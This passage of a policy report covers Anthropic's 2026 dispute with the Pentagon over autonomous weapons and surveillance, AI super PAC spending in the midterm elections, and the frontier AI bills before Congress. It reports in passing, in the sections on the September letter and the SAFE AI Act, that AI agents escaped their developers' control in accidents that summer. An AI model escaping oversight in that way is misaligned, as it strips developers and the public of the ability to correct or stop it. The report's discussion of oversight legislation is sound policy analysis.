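Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. Language models make mistakes that their makers cannot fully predict, and a mistake about who is a combatant can kill someone. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare dependably, so he could change his mind if the models improve. A hawk can answer that some defences, such as shooting down a swarm of drones, already require decisions faster than people can make them, and that China will not wait for American companies to feel ready. These points support testing particular systems in particular roles, but "all lawful uses" is a much wider permission.

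The objection to surveillance would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. Federal agencies can buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. Until recently the volume of records offered some protection, because no agency had enough analysts to read them all. A model could combine those records into a profile of each person. During the negotiations Anthropic told the department that existing law "was not written to address" this, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. Such a promise would offer similarly little protection on weapons, because the main American limit on their autonomy has been a Pentagon directive calling for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which the department can rewrite on its own.

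Longtermists have a further reason to care about both limits. A government that wants to crush its opponents has always needed many soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and some refuse. Machines that can watch and kill without those people would remove that obstacle. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", including in democracies. Progressives had given similar warnings about police and immigration agencies for years without any interest in superintelligence.

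A private contract is a poor way to protect the public, and this is the weakness in Anthropic's position. The company could drop its remaining limits under commercial pressure, as it had already dropped most of the others, and these limits never bound its competitors.

### Rivals, hawks and progressives

Anthropic's competitors gave the department what it wanted. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, through technical safeguards and references to existing law. Days later, after complaints from users and staff, he admitted that the deal had looked rushed and added stronger wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". But if OpenAI's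 account of its contract is right, the department gave OpenAI terms close to those it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which makes the punishment look more personal.

Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies' caution and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade groups, whose members also sell to the government and could face similar treatment, also filed in support of Anthropic.

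Senior members of Congress concerned with defence and intelligence criticised the department's methods more than its aims, without endorsing Anthropic's two limits. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the two sides to keep negotiating. Thom Tillis, a Republican, complained that the department was quarrelling publicly with an important supplier. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and long a hawk on Chinese technology, accused the department of bullying.

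Hawks outside Congress went further and backed Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a supporting brief signed by Michael Sobolik, a China hawk at the Hudson Institute, and Saif Khan, whose research had helped make the case for chip controls. Former service secretaries and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta also supported the company. The court received fifteen briefs for Anthropic on 22 April and only one for the department, which Thayer filed a day later. These numbers are a poor measure of opinion, since people who agree with the government usually leave the arguing to its lawyers, but the names show that the designation troubled people who want a strong military.

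Progressives were less divided. Elizabeth Warren told Hegseth that the designation looked like retaliation and that she feared the department was pressing companies for tools to spy on Americans. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion* (2026) brought two leading civil liberties groups into the case a week after Anthropic sued, and the American Federation of Teachers later joined a brief with a group of investors. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a moderate Democrat who once worked for the CIA, proposed legal limits on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Religious groups, including Catholic theologians and the Faith Family Technology Network, also filed for Anthropic, giving it some support from the populist right's natural constituency. People on all sides remained suspicious of Anthropic's motives, and that February it had given money to a group backing candidates who favour AI rules.

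### The safety co-option argument

Some progressives think Anthropic and the safety movement helped to create the problem. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written before the dispute, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute begin with the safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft, whose builders must show that the chance of disaster stays below an agreed threshold. For a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems, the threshold is roughly one in a billion flight hours. No government has agreed on such thresholds for AI.

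Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations replaced established safety methods with vaguer terms of their own, and used talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify bringing AI into the military quickly. The military could then put a general-purpose model into a weapons system without holding it to the standard that engineers would demand of any other component. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and expect it to make the United States less secure, because its forces would depend on unreliable systems that enemies could exploit.

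Anthropic's record partly fits the argument. It calls itself a safety company, yet it put Claude on classified networks and permitted offensive cyber operations long before anyone had shown failure rates as low as those expected in aviation. Its two limits also allow a wide range of uses in which Claude suggests a target and a hurried officer approves it. The appeals court's ruling fits better, because Katsas treated a model's safety constraints as the hazard and their removal as the precaution, which is nearly the reverse of what "safety" means to an engineer.

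The paper is less convincing about who caused this. Hegseth did not need longtermists to persuade him to adopt AI quickly, and in his January memo on "responsible AI" he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". When Anthropic refused to supply autonomous weapons, it also said the technology had not been shown to be reliable enough, a reason Khlaaf and Myers West would welcome. Without companies like Anthropic, the department would probably have bought the same kind of model from a less scrupulous supplier, as it did after February.

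### An alliance against China meets the American military

Hawks and longtermists both want strict chip controls to restrain the Chinese government, though for different reasons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about restraining their own government. Hawks who believe that America must out-arm China have to care how quickly the Pentagon can use the best models, while longtermists worry about what any government might do with them. Anthropic's consistent support for strict chip controls did not protect it from Hegseth.

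Hawks who defended the company could do so without accepting its limits, because cutting the armed forces off from one of the best American models does not help the United States compete with China. Even the administration seemed to recognize this. In April, while the designation was in force, White House officials met Amodei to discuss the company's new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. In a separate matter, the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal of Mythos in June.

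A bill like Slotkin's would be a harder test for the alliance. If Congress banned autonomous killing and mass surveillance, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them, and Hegseth could not complain that a supplier was overruling elected officials. Hawks who signed briefs against the blacklisting would have to say whether they also support the limits.

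## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

In February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, the president of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, was already funding a richer group that wanted lighter rules. Each group belongs to a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The two networks and some smaller AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to calculations from official filings in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The safety network's favourite candidate lost, as did the candidate the industry network spent the most on in November.

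### How the two networks work

Leading the Future began in August 2025. It buys few advertisements itself and passes most of its money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. In October 2026 it added Building the Future to support candidates who favour data centres. Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to oppose it, and copied its use of separate groups for each party.

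| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm for Democrats** | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| **Arm for Republicans** | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| **Affiliated nonprofit** | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| **Leaders** | Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto | Former representatives Brad Carson (Democrat) and Chris Stewart (Republican) |
| **Largest known donors** | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit, not for elections; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
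| **Says it has raised** | Over $140 million by April 2026, with affiliates | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| **Super PACs' spending on races** | $37.6 million | $20.8 million by July 2026 |
| **Wants** | One federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Safety and transparency rules, chip controls, and no preemption without strong federal safeguards |

Leading the Future's own total is much higher than the one in its election filings because it includes nonprofits that do not have to report their donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's tracker of election filings, lists $80.8 million in receipts for the super PACs. The lead committee's accounts are consistent with this lower figure. The committee had paid out about $52 million by early November and, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network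 finished with just over $20 million.

Public First's donors are harder to identify. Its three super PACs received about $24 million from Public First Action, which can legally keep its donors' names secret. Axios found that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given over $2 million to the super PAC called Public First. The OpenAI employees were therefore funding opposition to a network that their company's president funds.

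Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that such payments hide who did the work. The super PACs deny breaking any rule, Bloomberg (2026) reported.

### The crypto industry's method

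Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake raised a very large sum before the 2024 elections, spent heavily against a few critics, and spent smaller amounts supporting friendly candidates in both parties. The spending against critics was meant to deter other legislators, since one who has watched a colleague lose may decide that a bill on cryptocurrency is not worth the risk.

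The best-known victim was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost in 2024 after crypto groups spent $40 million on his race. Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. An article published by the Office of Rep. Lieu attributes the law to the election spending. AI investors hired some of the same people. Vlasto speaks for both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and Moffatt co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose former employees staff the AI campaign, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

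The precedent was weaker than it looked. Brown was a Democrat running in a state that Donald Trump won easily, so he might have lost even without Fairshake's spending. In 2026 crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him from returning to the Senate, and he won. AI was also harder to defend than crypto, because many voters had strong feelings about data centres and their own jobs, while few had them about stablecoins.

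### What Anthropic's gifts could buy

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from spending its $20 million gift on election advertisements. News organisations had widely assumed the money would pay for them, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had publicly said otherwise. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. In July the company gave another $20 million on the same terms. Anthropic (2026) describes both gifts as money for public education and policy work.

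Educational advertising can be hard to distinguish from electioneering. In one advertisement, Public First Action told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Because it did not tell them how to vote, tax officials would not necessarily count the advertisement as political activity.

The restriction kept Anthropic's own money out of the races, but that money can still help the company's preferred side indirectly. If Anthropic pays for staff, polls and educational advertising, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on elections. A nonprofit of this kind may spend on elections as long as they are not its main activity, and lawyers usually take that to mean less than half of its budget. Anthropic's money increases the budget and therefore raises that limit.

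By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Transformer had wrongly suspected that Public First might be "a paper tiger" without Anthropic's cash for elections.

In April, Anthropic set up an ordinary political committee, AnthroPAC, to give money directly to candidates. Employees fund it voluntarily, and federal law limits each of them to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Critics suspect that the rules Anthropic promotes would help its business. Anthropic replies that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Both could be true, since mandatory safety tests would cost less for a company that already runs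 them than for a competitor that does not.

### New York's 12th district

The two networks fought hardest over the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Democrats were certain to keep the seat, so their primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose his successor. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future made him its first target. The group warned in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Jobs and Democracy spent heavily to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

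Published totals for the race range from about $15 million to over $21 million, mostly because journalists counted on different days. Super PACs must report large purchases within 48 hours, or 24 hours close to an election, so the totals keep rising. Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.9 million for Bores by 9 June, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). By primary day, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* put that figure at $10 million and the other side's spending at over $7 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, using filings up to 1 December, gives $15.03 million. About three quarters of the money for Bores therefore came in the last two weeks.

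Leading the Future ultimately spent $8.2 million against Bores, so the two networks together spent about $23.2 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for the same two networks. Late amendments may explain the difference, since Transformer updates its figures whenever a committee corrects a report. Neither total includes You Can Push Back, a super PAC set up by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

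Bores lost even though safety groups spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, so the industry's money does not clearly explain his defeat. The attacks may even have helped him. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* found that they seemed mainly to raise his profile in a crowded field. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the centre-left technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) after the vote that it was still early to call any of the networks' strategies a complete success or failure.

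The networks' own research does not settle the matter. Earlier in the campaign, each side gave Transformer a poll indicating that its own advertisements were working, but the two polls disagreed sharply (*Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*). Super PACs usually choose favorable polls to share with reporters.

Leading the Future had only limited success. It kept the author of a law it disliked out of Congress, but got a congressman who also wants AI safety rules. White told Michigan Public that one junior member would have had little influence on federal law anyway, and that the spending was meant as a message to other candidates. Bores thought the message had backfired, telling The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

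### North Carolina

The safety network and progressives supported different candidates in an earlier primary, in North Carolina's 4th district around Durham. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million for Valerie Foushee, the Democratic incumbent, who had helped lead House Democrats' work on AI. Bernie Sanders and other progressives backed her challenger, Nida Allam, a county commissioner. Foushee narrowly won. The $1.62 million was nearly half of the $3.48 million that the network's super PACs had reported spending when Transformer revealed the limits on Anthropic's gift.

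Both groups' choices made sense. Safety donors want members who already understand the subject and sit in the relevant meetings, and incumbents usually win. Progressives saw a super PAC linked to an AI company helping an established politician defeat a left-wing candidate, much as they complain the oil industry does. Anthropic's restriction was not yet public, so Allam's supporters had good reason to think the company was paying.

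The new Guardrails Alliance may offer a way around this quarrel, because no AI company funded it and progressives can therefore accept its help more easily. Democratic organisers founded it with money from technology workers, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety. In November it opposed Laurie Buckhout, the Republican candidate in North Carolina's 1st district, who lost. Leading the Future had supported her in the primary. However, the Alliance had only about $400,000 in the bank in July.

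Public First was courting hawks and the populist right. In July, Axios reported that Public First Action would spend $15 million on a project to support Republicans. It planned to promote Josh Hawley, who opposes federal preemption, and Tom Cotton, who leads the Senate version of the Chip Security Act, among others. It also planned advertisements for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on chips and other sensitive technology. One beneficiary was Representative Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida and whom Leading the Future was also helping through another committee. Because both sides supported Donalds, and he was already likely to win, his victory would be weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

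### What the advertisements said

Koltai (2026) found that advertisements funded by AI super PACs often did not mention AI, so most viewers would not have known that the campaigns had anything to do with it. Her study for the investigative group Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for or against candidates. She compared the videos, many of which are in Google's public archive of political advertising, and used election filings to trace the money behind them.

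The messages also contradicted one another. Think Big told voters in Utah that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's arms also took opposite attitudes to Trump in Texas, where Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

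A study of online video leaves out television, text messages and mail, which the networks also used. A count of campaigns gives a cheap video the same weight as an expensive one. But the contradictions do not depend on the count, because the filings show where the money came from.

Super PACs stay silent about AI because they want grateful allies in Congress and will use whatever message wins votes in a district. In a Republican primary, that message is more likely to be about Trump than about a federal framework for AI. The tactic may be effective, but it weakens any later claim that voters chose a candidate's position on AI, since nobody told them what it was. This applies to Public First as much as to the industry, although the polls give Public First less reason to avoid the subject.

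### South Carolina and the November results

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost. The spending totals for this race differ for the same reason as in New York. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) put the total at nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote, Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and White's tracker now shows $5.2 million, including spending on Graham's primary runoff. Transformer attributes $2.51 million of the support to Building the Future, which spent nothing on any other candidate.

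Other AI spending in contested seats had mixed results. The Alliance for a Better Future, listed in the table, is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
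| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

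Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Stan, citing a count by Fortune, reports that most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). A swing that large would have defeated many of these Republicans even without AI money.

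The networks had mostly stayed out of contested general-election races. Sledge, whose analysis appeared five days before the election, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to these races. The final share was probably a little higher, because Leading the Future's general-election spending rose from $7.4 million on 26 October to about $10 million. White found that nearly three quarters of the money went to competitive contests, but that figure covers crypto groups as well as AI groups and includes close primaries such as the one in Manhattan.

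Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had held back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, especially since voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. The networks may also have held back because a million dollars has more effect in a primary than in a general election. Primaries have fewer voters, who often know little about the candidates, while most people in a general election vote for their usual party.

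### What would show that the money worked

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were expected to be. By her count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than would be expected from picking candidates at random.

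The same caution applies to AI groups. White found that 105 of the 171 contests where crypto and AI groups spent money were safe, though only 18% of the money went to them. Supporting a candidate who is certain to win does not change the result. The spending may still make sense if the winner remembers it, but its value then depends on how the winner later votes.

Competitive races are better evidence, but they are not enough on their own, because super PACs choose where to spend. They may spend most where their candidate is in trouble, which would hide the effect of the money, or join a candidate who is already rising, which would make the money look more effective than it was. The best test would be an experiment in which a network showed its advertisements in a random selection of similar neighbourhoods, then compared their votes with those in the others. Campaigns sometimes run tests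 like this, but they have little reason to publish disappointing results.

To test whether the spending influenced officials, a researcher could compare how legislators voted on preemption before and after a network spent money for or against them, and check whether similar legislators whom the networks ignored changed in the same way. It is harder to detect whether fear of the spending kept legislators from introducing bills, because those bills leave no record. Shortly after the first advertisements against Bores, Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker RAISE Act, which she later signed. The timing suggests that the advertisements may have influenced her, but companies were already lobbying her directly, and Bores's race for Congress did not threaten her own job.

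Any fear of the industry that politicians felt in 2025 did not last. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded after the June primaries that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced". In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Public opinion and the 2028 campaign

Most Americans take the risk of harm from AI seriously, and likely voters trust Democrats more than Republicans to deal with the subject, according to a September 2026 YouGov poll of nearly 1,500 voters. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) cites the poll without giving the wording of the questions. The wording matters because "harm" could mean a lost job, a higher electricity bill or human extinction, and each coalition would read the answer as support for its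 own programme. The Politico poll on the risk of AI destroying humanity was more specific.

None of these results shows that people vote on AI. Mills and Curi say that the economy still matters most to voters. A voter can believe that AI is dangerous and still choose a senator because of food prices. AI may influence votes more as an economic issue than as a separate one, because voters increasingly connect it with jobs and energy bills.

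Democrats who may run for president are acting as though AI will become a bigger issue. The research firm Upswing analysed nearly 30,000 X posts from accounts linked to 21 possible candidates, and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who hold office, from 1 January to 15 October. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often. Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Kamala Harris were among those who said more about AI.

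Upswing did the analysis for Reset Tech, which lobbies for regulation and so had an interest in finding a trend. The analysis also measured talk about technology in general, and the most common subjects were data centres and phones in schools. These are concerns of progressives and parents, and a Democrat who attacks data centres may not support the tests for frontier models that longtermists want.

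Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more AI regulation, announced a research project on how to talk to voters about AI, with an initial $1.1 million in funding. Its chief program officer, Maddie Kriger, said the group wanted to be ready if there were "more and worse AI incidents" within a year, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). The Democratic data analyst David Shor described AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation.

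Republicans have a harder choice because many of their voters worry about AI, but Trump has embraced the industry, and a candidate who wants his support cannot easily attack it. Ron DeSantis, who is widely expected to run for president again, has gone furthest in breaking with Trump on AI. Public First wants to make it easier for other Republicans to do the same, while Leading the Future still has over $20 million to spend on discouraging them.

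## The frontier AI bills of 2026

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about what a federal law on advanced AI should contain. Many of them had worked together to oppose preemption, but now they had to agree on what Congress should do. By early December, three new or revised bills included much of what they had asked for, and an older bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was still waiting for a vote.

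### The letter to Senate leaders

In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the signatories made three demands that they called the "minimum threshold" for a federal law. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They wanted compulsory, independent evaluations of advanced models and of how companies develop them. They also wanted federal rules to be a floor, so that states could set stricter ones.

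The longtermist signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode. Progressive signatories included Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress Action and Consumer Reports, and the Institute for Family Studies signed from the populist right. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose colleagues want AI development to stop, also signed, as did Alex Bores, who had lost his primary in June. No union, AI company or hawkish think tank signed.

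The signatories left most of what they disagree about out of the letter. They did not mention job losses, data centres, electricity bills, discrimination or China, and they named whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots only as other matters that deserved attention. The Institute for Family Studies probably would not have signed a letter that demanded bias audits, and a demand to stop building data centres would have divided the safety groups.

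### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of cooperation five years earlier in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), arguing that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could campaign for the same policies without agreeing on why. They called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. Judges can agree on who should win a case without sharing a theory of the constitution, and the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights without settling where rights come from. The method suits urgent problems when the deeper dispute will not end soon.

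Stix and Maas also warned that public quarrels could lead officials to treat the two camps as rival interest groups. The camps quarreled publicly in 2023 over Horizon's fellows. Stix and Maas suggested four subjects for cooperation: the publication of risky research, military AI, disinformation, and tools that manipulate people. Their list did not include compulsory testing of frontier models, on which the camps eventually agreed.

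The September letter gives reasons as well as policies, which is more than Stix and Maas thought necessary. Public Citizen and Common Cause endorsed the claim that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which many progressives had called a distraction three years before. The summer's accidents, in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, had made the claim easier to accept. The signatories' second reason was that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust, and a consumer group could sign on that basis alone, whatever it thought about extinction.

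Stix and Maas listed three weaknesses of such agreements. They can break down without warning, because nobody has worked out where the common ground ends. They can cut short a debate that might have produced a better policy. They can also be so vague that they settle nothing. The letter is most vulnerable to the last problem. Everyone can support "independent" evaluations, but the signatories left open two questions that anyone drafting a bill has to decide: who should pay the evaluators, and whether a bad result should stop a release.

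### How the bills compare

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) has the best comparison of the three newer bills. The table adds the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. A dash means their comparison mentions no such provision.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | July: three members of each party. Revised: Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) |
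| **Who is covered** | July: developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; main duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models | Developers above a set amount of computing power |
| **Who tests** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Energy Department |
| **Who can stop a release** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary | Release is illegal if the developer refuses testing |
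| **Liability** | — | — | Developers answer for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Fines for refusing to take part |
| **Limits on capability growth** | None | None | CAISI may set them | None |
| **State laws** | July: override in three areas. Revised: stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | No override |
| **Start** | July: rules due in 180 days, company duties after a year | — | Emergency powers almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Testing programme within 90 days |

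Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the four, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would make the most powerful developers submit their models to a new Energy Department programme before releasing them. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has supercomputers and staff cleared to handle weapons secrets. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, but the bill does not let the department reject a model for testing badly.

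The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the bills on who must do what. It divides developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by "independent verification organizations", which would need a licence from a new under secretary of commerce. These organisations would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licence if models they had verified proved not to be safe enough.

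The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Safety measures count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is odd for risks of this size, because a developer who expects a model to cure diseases could justify a considerable chance of disaster. Assessors would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, which nobody can do reliably.

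The Commerce Department could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a company uses only internally, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan's revised version drops the override of stronger state laws but still sets no binding federal safety standards. It therefore meets the letter's second and third demands but not the first.

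Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Formalising it matters to companies because a statute can specify which models need approval and what developers must show to get it, while the administration keeps its present framework secret.

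Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newer bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Early testing matters because a model can do damage while its makers are still testing it, as the summer's accidents showed. The Commerce Department would set mandatory safety standards for models. CAISI, which now tests models only when companies agree, could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or how much computing and other resources went into them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

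### Which coalition asked for each provision

Longtermists had asked for most of the bills' main provisions since 2023: testing before release, outside audits, accident reports and a power to stop dangerous models. All four bills use a computing threshold or the word "frontier" to direct the rules at the companies that longtermists worry about most. Others wanted such rules too, and Sam Altman and Blumenthal both called for licensing in 2023.

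The limits on capability growth have a more unusual source, the AI companies' own employees. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, responded with a modest bill to have CAISI track how well AI systems can improve AI. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could act on what it found. But the employees wanted an international effort, and a limit on American companies alone would face the same objection about China as Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence.

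Progressives had a clearer influence on who writes and enforces the rules. When Jacobs introduced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, she said "No industry gets to police itself," a line that any consumer group could have written. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promised civil penalties. Progressives have long favored liability too, because it lets injured people act when regulators do not. Parents' groups want the same right against chatbot companies, but the SAFE AI Act covers unintended actions by models, so it might not help a child harmed by a chatbot that was working as designed. None of the main provisions in the three newer bills deals with progressives' other concerns, such as discrimination, wages or electricity prices.

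The floor for state laws came from the whole alliance against preemption. In June, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) he judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. Even supporters of the narrower July bill had reservations, and one quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states", and the floor was probably a reason for her to join.

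Hawks got less, though the idea of a federal regulator was partly theirs. In the previous Congress, the Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The July FRONTIER Act would require companies to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, a measure hawks would want. But it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The armed forces' own lawful uses of AI would fall outside that definition, so the bill would not address autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic fought the Pentagon over.

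The July text also addresses some of the accelerationists' concerns. Jay Obernolte, its lead Republican sponsor, wanted rules that kept pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, which protects smaller companies from a gradual expansion of the rules. But if better methods let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

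The September letter's effect is harder to judge. The sponsors of all three newer bills accepted its demand for a floor, and Jacobs's language is close to the signatories'. But the summer's accidents and the Democratic victory in November also favored stronger bills, and either could have produced them without the letter. The signatories' main contribution may have been to show Democrats that they would lose nearly all their natural allies on the issue if they supported preemption.

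### Anthropic's draft

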